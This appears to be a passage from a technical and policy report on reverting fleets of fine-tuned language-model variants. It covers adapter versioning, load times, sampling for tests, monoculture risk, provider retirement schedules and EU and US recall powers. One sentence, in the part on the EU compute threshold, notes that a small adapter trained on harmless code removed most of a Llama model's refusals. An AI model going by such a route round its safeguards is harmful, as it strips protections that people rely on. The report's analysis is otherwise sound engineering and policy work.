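An operator can revert a fleet in one action only if they have already recorded the pairs. Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026), a system for training and serving large numbers of adapters, keeps such a record. Later training cannot alter an exported adapter file. Each variant's record lists the base version it needs, its rank, the matrices it changes and all its exported versions. Customers request a variant by name, and the service looks up which version that name currently refers to. A rollback switches the name to an earlier version.

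Before loading an adapter, MinT checks that the base's family, the adapter's rank, the matrices it changes and the layout of its numbers all fit the running model. The old base and the March base could match on all four, so an operator should also compare the exact version of the base, preferably by the hash of the weights file.

To revert a whole fleet, the operator needs a dated list with one tested pair per customer. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* proposes a similar system, in which every update creates a new fixed version and a snapshot records which version of each part is in use. The operator reverts by selecting an older snapshot, but the same files may still give slightly different answers on different hardware. *Macaron-V1* (2026), which uses MinT, also warns that its records show where a model came from but are not enough to reproduce a result.

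Conversations in progress need separate handling. As a model reads a conversation, the server stores intermediate results for each word or part of a word so it doesn't have to recompute them for the next reply. If the operator changes the weights halfway through, the new version would continue from the old version's intermediate results, a mixture that nobody has tested. *LiveLoRA* (2026) calls a session *version coherent* when its adapter, its stored results and its prediction for the next word all come from one version. Its method converts stored results when the adapter changes on a frozen base. If the base changes too, the safest course is to discard the stored results and have the restored model reread the conversation from the beginning.

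### How long the switch takes

Loading an adapter is faster than making and loading a merged copy. In MinT's tests with a 4-billion-weight model, loading the adapter took 0.036 seconds, while making and loading the merged copy took 72 seconds. For a 30-billion-weight model, the times were 46 seconds and 402 seconds.

The delay grows when many adapters are needed at once, because the server loads them one at a time. When requests arrived for 16 different adapters that weren't in memory, the first took 1.4 seconds to load and the last was ready after 23.3 seconds. These were rank-1 adapters for the 30-billion-weight model, on a server with four GPUs that could keep about 550 adapters in memory. The 600 adapters in the stored pairs would need two such servers, and each would take about seven minutes to load its half. Packing each adapter's thousands of small pieces into fewer, larger ones made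 the loading step more than eight times faster.

Loading also slows responses for customers whose variants are working normally. When new adapters went into service immediately, 5% of requests to existing variants waited 24 seconds or more for their first word. MinT can instead load adapters in the background, a few at a time, and accept requests for each one only once it is ready. This cut that wait to 9.6 seconds, but preparing 32 adapters took 409 seconds. At that rate, each of the two servers would need about an hour for its 300 adapters, so an operator in a hurry should start with the busiest variants.

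### Keeping several bases running

A quick rollback also requires the old base to be running or ready to run. Two versions of a base can't share memory the way adapters can share a base. If the March update changed W to W + D, D generally takes as much memory as W, so the provider needs a full copy of each version.

A second live copy of a 200-gigabyte base takes as much memory as 100 adapters of 2 gigabytes each. Its weights alone would occupy three 80-gigabyte GPUs. Four versions of the base would take 800 gigabytes, before counting the duplicate copies that a busy service needs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it retires old models because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number. It gave this reason in its November 2025 commitments on model retirement and repeated it in February 2026, when it made an exception for Claude Opus 3.

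Keeping weights in storage is much cheaper. In the same commitments, the company promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists. An operator can bring back a base stored this way, but first has to find free GPUs and load it.

In the example, the provider has had to keep the old base running for the 150 customers who never moved, so the rollback can begin at once. But the servers running the old base would then have to handle all 1,000 customers, which is almost seven times the load if customers send similar numbers of requests. The provider would have to switch servers from the March base to the old one in batches and move customers across as space became available.

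### How many variants to test

Nobody can test a large fleet thoroughly in an afternoon, so an operator may want to check a random sample. Suppose 1% of the variants are broken after the rollback. Each randomly chosen variant has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that a sample of n contains no broken ones is

0.99ⁿ

If 1% of the variants are broken, the chance that n randomly chosen variants all work is 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one broken variant, 0.99^n must be no more than 0.05. That requires n to be at least log 0.05 / log 0.99, or 298.1, so the operator has to test 299 variants. The number is nearly the same for a fleet of 100,000 as for a fleet of a million. In a fleet of 1,000 with ten broken, 258 tests are enough, because each working variant tested noticeably raises the share of broken ones among the rest.

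The sample can show the operator that something is wrong, but not which other variants are broken. Even if all 299 sampled variants pass, the fault rate could be just under 1%, which in a fleet of 100,000 would mean almost 1,000 broken variants. To detect a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the operator would have to test 2,995. MinT's developers checked 256 adapter files out of a million and found no errors. Even if more than 11,000 of the million files had been bad, a random check of that size would have had about a 5% chance of missing them all. The developers' check covered only the files, not the quality of the variants' answers.

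The calculation assumes that the test detects every broken variant. If it detects only 80% of them, the sample has to grow from 299 to 373.

Operators can save work by sampling where faults are most likely. If the provider put the old base under the adapters of the 250 newer customers, those untested pairs would be the ones to sample first. If all ten broken variants were among them, a random sample of 64 from that group would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The operator should test the busiest variants individually, whatever the sample finds.

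### Faults behind an unchanged average

Suppose a variant answered 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly in June, and the restored version also answers 900 correctly. The restored version might get 60 questions wrong that the June version got right, and 60 right that the June version got wrong. Accuracy is still 90%, but a customer whose work depends on the first 60 has a worse model.

Averages across a fleet have the same weakness. If 990 variants each improve by 0.1 percentage points and ten each lose 9.9 points, the fleet's average doesn't change.

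Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (*MUSCLE*, 2024) found negative flips across a range of tasks after updates such as Llama 1 to Llama 2, even though they had retrained each adapter on the new base with the same procedure. They count flips as a share of all questions, which gives a rate of 6% in the example. Chen and colleagues count them as a share of the questions the old version got right, which gives 6.7%, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

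Echterhoff and colleagues also argue for counting cases where one wrong answer replaces another, because people learn to work around familiar mistakes. A clerk may know that the model always confuses two product codes and correct the mistake by habit. If a rollback changes which codes it confuses, the clerk may miss the new errors.

Returning to an older pair will cause some flips even if the rollback works perfectly, because the June variants had learned things that the February ones hadn't. An operator can find these flips by running the same recorded requests through both versions and listing every answer that changed. Customers can then judge which changes matter. Echterhoff and colleagues trained an extra adapter to stay closer to the old variant's answers, which reduced negative flips by up to 40%. This method suits planned updates but takes too long for an emergency.

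### Staged release

In a staged release, the operator moves a small part of the fleet first, and the rest only if that part works. The operator might restore ten variants, then 100, then all of them. This way, any fault in the rollback itself affects few customers, and the variants that haven't moved provide a comparison.

Small stages reveal common faults but usually miss rare ones. If 1% of restored variants are broken, a stage of ten variants has about a 10% chance of including a broken one, and a stage of 100 has a 63% chance. Alternatively, the operator can send a small share of every variant's requests to its restored version. This covers the whole fleet from the start, but a variant that gets only a few requests a month will produce almost no evidence of whether its restored version works.

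Staging also keeps the remaining customers on the flawed base for longer. It is better to move everyone at once and look for broken variants afterwards if the flaw leaks private data, but a few days' delay does little harm if the flaw only makes answers slightly longer.

The same method could have limited the damage in March. If the provider had updated 100 customers and waited, only those 100 would have been exposed to the flaw during the wait. But the flaw in the example took three months to discover, so the provider would almost certainly have missed it in a one-week stage and updated everyone else.

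### The argument against a uniform fleet

Only the 150 customers who ignored the March update avoided the flaw. If the provider had forced everyone to update, all 1,000 would have had it. Researchers call this kind of dependence *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy the crops of a region that grows only one variety.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or a somewhat more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second gets the second name on the same list. If that firm uses its own evaluator, it often has a different favourite, who is on average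 a better choice than the second name on an equally accurate list. Under fairly general conditions, at some level of algorithm accuracy, each firm does best by using the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

This loss arises because the firms compete for the same candidates. In most fleets the variants serve organizations that don't compete this way, such as a bank sorting complaints and a hospital writing letters, so the main danger is still that all the variants fail at once.

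Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) did not say how large the loss could be. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that in a more general version of the model, firms acting in their own interest still achieve at least half of the best possible total. The proof assumes that each source of advice is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If sources can violate this assumption without restriction, the loss has no limit. A badly flawed update could violate it, so the result offers little reassurance about this kind of failure.

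In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one, however the firms choose. That is right about hiring, but the number of variants a bad update damages isn't fixed, and it can damage all of them at once.

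Their more useful point is that a single shared algorithm may make discrimination and other faults easier to detect and remove, because the results trace back to one source. In the example, one customer's complaint could lead the provider to the flaw in all 850 variants. If each customer ran an unrelated model, each would have to find the faults in its own model.

### How alike the failures are

The case for variety depends on different models failing in different ways. *Picking on the Same Person* tested whether systems built on a shared base fail the same people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. If two systems each fail 10% of people and the failures are unrelated, 1% of people should be failed by both. If 3% are failed by both, the ratio is 3.

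The results were mixed. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch on the same small dataset had more similar failures than models built on a shared base. In tests on text, failures were most similar when the researchers left the base unchanged and trained only a final classifier. Full fine-tuning produced failures about as similar as those from a method that left 99.92% of the base's weights unchanged. The number of weights two variants share is therefore a poor guide to how many failures they share.

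Closely related language models can choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two related models, a Llama 3.1 text model and a Llama 3.2 model that handles images, on four-option multiple-choice questions. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

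Buying models from several developers may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) warn that such figures depend on what researchers count as independent. Two models may agree simply because some questions are easy and others hard. When they allowed for difficulty in a comparison of 72 language models, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared. But when nearly all the models in a sample are alike, their shared mistakes make questions look hard, which hides the similarity. How much protection a second developer offers is still uncertain.

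### When isolation is worth more than common control

One way to compare the two approaches is to count how many variants have the flaw and for how long. Suppose the flaw takes 90 days to notice. With common control, all 1,000 variants receive the update and the provider reverts them in one day, which makes 91,000 variant-days. If customers manage their own versions, 850 receive the update and take, say, 30 days on average to revert, which makes 102,000. Common control has a slightly lower total, although it exposes more customers. If only 500 had updated, the total would be 60,000, and isolation would have the lower total.

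More generally, isolation gives the lower total when the share of variants that update is less than

(time to notice + time to revert together) / (time to notice + time to revert separately)

With these figures the threshold is 91/120, or 76%. If customers noticed the flaw within a day, the threshold would fall to 2/31, or about 6%. Isolation is therefore most valuable against faults that stay hidden for a long time, while common control is better for obvious ones. The formula treats every variant-day as equally harmful, so it understates the value of isolation if a simultaneous failure is worse than the same number of separate ones, for example because customers have no working service to switch to.

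The March base is the old base, W, plus an update, D. The 150 customers who stayed on W avoid any flaw in D, but a flaw in W affects all 1,000. If the provider then repairs W, every customer who refuses the repair keeps the flaw, so common control is clearly better in that case.

A provider can also have some of both by asking some customers to stay on the old base for a few months after each update, while keeping every variant on the same stored list. This would require keeping one more base in memory, but the provider could compare the two groups' answers for signs of a hidden flaw and would have a running base to return to if it found one.

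## Who decides when variants are withdrawn

A team can return to a base model only while someone pays to keep it running. On a hosted service, the provider decides how long to do that, and the large providers have quite different rules about when they retire a base model and what happens to the variants built on it.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI shuts down every tuned model on the same day as its base. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down on 14 January 2027. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised ones, but it doesn't explain why these models got the shorter period. It can give less notice when safety or compliance requires it. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

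OpenAI is also closing its tuning service in stages. In May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never tuned a model, and in July from those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else on 6 January 2027. A GPT-4.1 variant trained on 5 January will be usable for nine days.

Microsoft sets separate dates for ending the training and deployment of fine-tuned variants. In its June 2026 schedule, it planned to retire plain GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026. Existing customers can keep training variants of it until at least 14 April 2027 and running them until 14 October 2027, so a variant can run for a year after its base retires. Customers can't call the plain model during that year, but its weights must still be on Microsoft's servers, since an adapter is useless without them. When Microsoft first extended support for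 GPT-4o variants, it explained that not every customer had time to retrain and evaluate before the base retired.

These dates can change. In February 2026 davevoutila gave 31 March 2027 as the end date for fine-tuned GPT-4o, but by June the schedule had moved it to 1 October 2027. Microsoft doesn't grant extensions to individual customers. It also reserves the right to retire a model on shortened notice in an emergency, if the model turns out to have compliance or security problems.

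### Amazon and Apple

Amazon changed its rules for withdrawing models from Bedrock in September 2026. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models that arrived before 7 September. These stay available for at least 12 months, including a final notice period of at least six months, called Legacy. Three months into the notice period, the model's developer may raise the price. For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* drops the shared 12-month minimum and refers customers to each model's information page. Most of these models get six months' notice, but some get only 45 days. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms instead.

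The old and new rules treat customised models alike. Once the base model enters its notice period, customers can't tune it any further or reserve new capacity for it. They can keep using their existing variants and deploy them again on demand. After the end date, requests fail, and AWS does not automatically move customers to a newer model.

During the notice period, customers may lose access to a model after 15 days without using it. A known-good version held in reserve normally gets no traffic, so its owner should send it a few test requests every week to keep access.

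Notice can also be shorter than the general rule. AWS lists Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as entering its notice period in Mumbai on 10 October 2026 and ending there on 13 November, 34 days later. The model ended in eleven other regions in September, two of them reserved for the US government, and in Canada on 27 November. An operator whose adapters must stay in particular regions, as Company X's did, could therefore face several end dates within one cloud.

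On Apple's devices, the user can trigger the withdrawal. Apple dropped support for adapters in version 27 of its operating systems, so an app's variant stops working when the user installs that update, and the app's developer can't postpone this. For a while, the developer may have to provide an adapter for people still on version 26 and something else for the rest. In *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee suggests the company's new Core AI framework for developers who want more customisation.

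### One base, several end dates

Two variants of the same base can therefore end at very different times, even if their owners trained them on identical examples.

| Base model | Where it runs | Plain base ends | Tuned variants end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Microsoft's commercial cloud | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Amazon Bedrock | 30 March 2027 | 30 March 2027 |
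| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | A customer's own servers | When the customer decides | When the customer decides |
| Apple's on-device model, version 26 | Users' devices | When the user installs version 27 | When the user installs version 27 |

In its separate cloud for the US government, Microsoft keeps even the plain GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027.

A customer can't move a variant directly from the host that is closing to the one that is staying open. Microsoft invites OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and code, which means running a new fine-tuning job and testing the result. Under the June schedule, new customers could fine-tune GPT-4.1 at Microsoft only until the base model retired on 14 October 2026. OpenAI announced its own shutdown of the model that same day, so an OpenAI customer who waited for the announcement was probably too late.

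All the replacements on offer are newer models. Microsoft retired two 2024 versions of GPT-4o from its standard service on 31 March 2026 and moved their users to GPT-5.1. Customers can choose to upgrade early, at retirement, or never, but a deployment set never to upgrade stops working when its model retires. A tuned variant is not replaced automatically, and requests to it return an error after its deployment retires.

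Retirement can thus remove the version that an operator planned to return to. For example, a bank might move its complaints assistant from a tuned GPT-4.1 at OpenAI to a newer model in December 2026, then discover in February that the new assistant misfiles complaints about fraud. The bank could have gone back within minutes in December, but by February OpenAI no longer runs the old variant, even though it is still on the bank's list of tested pairs.

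The bank should therefore do its most demanding tests while both versions are available. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models before switching. The time for this is limited, since Microsoft names an official replacement only 90 to 120 days before a model retires. It says an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers needed it. A flaw that takes three months to notice, like the one in the March update example, would be found just as the old base was retired.

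An emergency shutdown is the only kind of withdrawal that reliably reaches every hosted variant, including merged and fully tuned ones. It stops the flaw everywhere on that service at once, but customers have nothing to run until they rebuild their variants. A provider would therefore have to weigh the harm from the flaw against the harm from cutting off every customer on the same day.

### OpenAI's reason for ending tuning

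OpenAI's retirement notice gives no reason for closing the tuning service. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on its developer forum, a customer refers to the idea that models from GPT-5.5 onwards will follow instructions well. OpenAI's argument seems to be that customers can now write in a prompt what the model once had to learn from examples. Other customers suspect different motives. One thinks OpenAI lacks the processors, and another, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guesses that the company wants to save money and complains that the change "hurts the main appeal" of its services.

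The customers' most concrete objection is that they will lose what they paid for. One customer with a tuned GPT-4.1 mini asks whether the money and computing time were wasted. They largely were, though the customer can still use the training examples to tune an open model or test a prompt. Another objects that OpenAI's newer models cost developers more, which matters to anyone who chose tuning so they could run a small, cheap model.

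OpenAI's argument is convincing for a house style, an output format or a set of rules that fits on a few pages. It is weaker when the customer has thousands of examples of a judgement that nobody has managed to write down. Bridgewater's tuned filter for financial information was more accurate than GPT-5.5 and much cheaper, so at least in that case a newer general model had not made tuning unnecessary.

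### Prompts and documents instead of weights

Customisation is much easier to reverse when customers move it into prompts. A prompt is text, so its owner can store every version, see which sentence changed and restore an old version in seconds. Nobody can read the entries of BA that way. A prompt can also still be used after its base model is retired, whereas an adapter usually becomes useless.

The base model's developer also benefits if every customer runs the same weights W and supplies only a prompt, because a fix D then changes the model to W + D for all of them. Customers have no old adapters that could interfere with the fix and no merged copies that would miss it. A prompt can still conflict with a fix, as an adapter can, if the prompt tells the model to correct a mistake that the new base no longer makes, but the customer can at least find that line and delete it.

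The known-good version is still a combination, here of a prompt and a dated base model. When the base model is retired, the customer has to test the same prompt on another model, where it may behave differently. Moving to prompts makes the customer's own mistakes easy to undo, but the customer still has no control over the base model.

OpenAI has also handed the storage of prompts back to its customers. It used to let them save reusable prompts on its servers, but it set that feature to end on 30 November 2026, along with its hosted evaluation tools, and told customers to put the prompts in their own application code. A customer can now keep a prompt and its tests in one code repository and restore both at once. But OpenAI no longer holds a list of saved prompts. If a widely copied prompt turned out to be harmful, the company could detect and block requests containing it, but could not restore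 the earlier version for everyone.

Facts that change are often better kept in documents than in a fine-tuned variant. In retrieval, software searches a customer's files for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. A retailer with a new returns policy can replace one file instead of retraining a variant, and can restore the old file if the new one is wrong.

Retrieval usually depends on a second model, though. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers so that the software can find passages with similar meanings. Lists from different embedding models aren't comparable, so when the provider retires the embedding model, the customer has to process every document again. Microsoft plans to retire OpenAI's embedding models on 15 April 2027. But the customer still has the documents, and reprocessing them is routine compared with retraining a fleet of variants.

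Apple gave similar advice before it dropped adapters. It told developers to get as much as they could from prompts and tools that fetch outside information before considering an adapter, because every operating system update could require them to retrain it.

### Contracts and practical control

Customers of a hosted service have fairly limited power over the variants they call "ours." Customers of Microsoft's serverless product, for example, can't download their variants, so they can't keep them beyond Microsoft's retirement date. A customer that has downloaded the weights can run the variant indefinitely, and the base model's developer can stop this only by enforcing a contract or licence that gives it that right.

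*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, suggests terms for such contracts. The customer would report its tuning promptly, supply documentation, accept audits and limits on what it may change, and compensate the developer for fines caused by the customer's breach. These terms would solve much of the lineage problem, because the developer would know which variants exist. But they would not require the customer to install a fix or stop using a flawed version. A developer that wants to revert variants on its customers' servers would need to add both requirements, with a deadline and some proof of compliance.

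Developers who publish weights openly have less room for such terms. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties, and the European Commission says a licence qualifies only if people may freely use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict use in particularly risky applications. A clause that let the developer cancel everyone's right to use the model would go much further, and the developer might well lose the exemption.

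### The EU's power to recall a model

A public authority can also take a model off the market. Under the text of the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93* page). In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall is also meant to take existing copies out of use. The Commission can instead ask for measures that reduce a risk, which could presumably include a rollback.

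The 2026 amendments left this power in place. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes changes that mainly delay other duties, especially those for high-risk uses.

A recall is likely to be a last resort. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its conduct. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says these powers start on 2 August 2026 and calls technical dialogue a "first tool of choice". The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its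 worldwide annual turnover.

Article 93 does not mention derived models, so whether it covers them depends on what counts as "the model" and who counts as its provider. The European Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large initial training run as a single model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name.

If a provider updates W to W + D and D is flawed, engineers see a good version and a flawed one, but under the Commission's reading both belong to one model. A request to recall "the model" could therefore remove both. The Commission would have to name the version it wants recalled, or ask for a specific remedy, to leave the provider a version to roll back to.

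### When the customer becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm across the EU). As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

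Hardly any tuning comes close to the threshold of 33% of the base's training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data, so if someone tunes all the weights, the share of compute is roughly the amount of tuning data divided by the amount of original data. If a base was trained on 15 trillion tokens and a customer makes three passes through 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, the tuning uses 15 million tokens, a millionth of the original training. Even 2,000 such customers together would reach only 0.2%.

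If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other.

The computing power used in tuning is a poor measure of whether the tuning has made a model less safe. The compute test would not cover the small adapter, trained on harmless code, that removed most of one Llama model's refusals, although the broader wording about systemic risk might cover a comparable change to a more powerful model. The test has practical advantages, since a company can calculate the result in advance and a small business doesn't take on a large developer's duties by tuning a chatbot. The Commission calls the test primarily forward-looking and says it may change.

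The rule is also unsettled. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't say whether a series of small modifications should be counted together. In a chain like the insurer's, where each variant starts from the one before, the outcome could depend heavily on whether a court counts only the last modification or all of them.

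In practice, the reach of a recall would probably differ between three groups of variants:

- **Hosted variants.** For tuning through a provider's service, the guidelines say that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. A customer who never holds the weights may not count as the modifier, so a recall of the base could include the variant. The provider can also switch it off directly.
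- **Downloaded variants below the threshold.** The modifier isn't a provider, so Article 93 gives the Commission nobody to address except the base's developer. Orrick reads the rules as leaving responsibility with that developer, unless the modifier markets the variant under its own name. But the developer may not know that the variant exists, and, as with Stable Diffusion 1.5, it can't delete other people's copies.
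- **Variants above the threshold.** The modifier is a provider in its own right, and the Commission would probably need to make a separate request. If the base was a model with systemic risk, the law presumes that the variant is one too.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4.1, have until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI will have shut down GPT-4.1 on its own service by then, but under Microsoft's schedule customers can run tuned versions until October 2027. Some duties could therefore begin after the developer has stopped offering the model directly.

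Under a separate rule for finished systems, someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become that system's provider, regardless of the one-third test, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A bank that turns a general model into a tool for assessing people's creditworthiness could therefore take on a system provider's duties after a tuning job that cost a few hundred dollars. Supervision may also be divided. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office alone supervises a system when the same provider built both the system and its underlying model. A bank's tool built on another company's model doesn't meet that condition, so one authority might supervise the flawed base model and another the bank's variant.

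### Orders to delete models in the United States

American regulators have required the deletion of models because of the data used to train them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, and required it to delete the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The same reasoning should extend to a tuned variant of such a model, because W + BA still contains the weights learned partly from the photos. It is harder to apply to a distilled model, which need not contain any of those weights.

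An order of this kind binds the company it names, so it may not cover copies held by others. In its 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in its shops, the FTC went further and required the company to tell third parties to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. A company facing such a demand for a base model with many fine-tuned variants would need the same list of descendants that it needs for a rollback. It would also have to delete its stored copy of the base, so it could not return to that version or use it as a teacher for the replacements.
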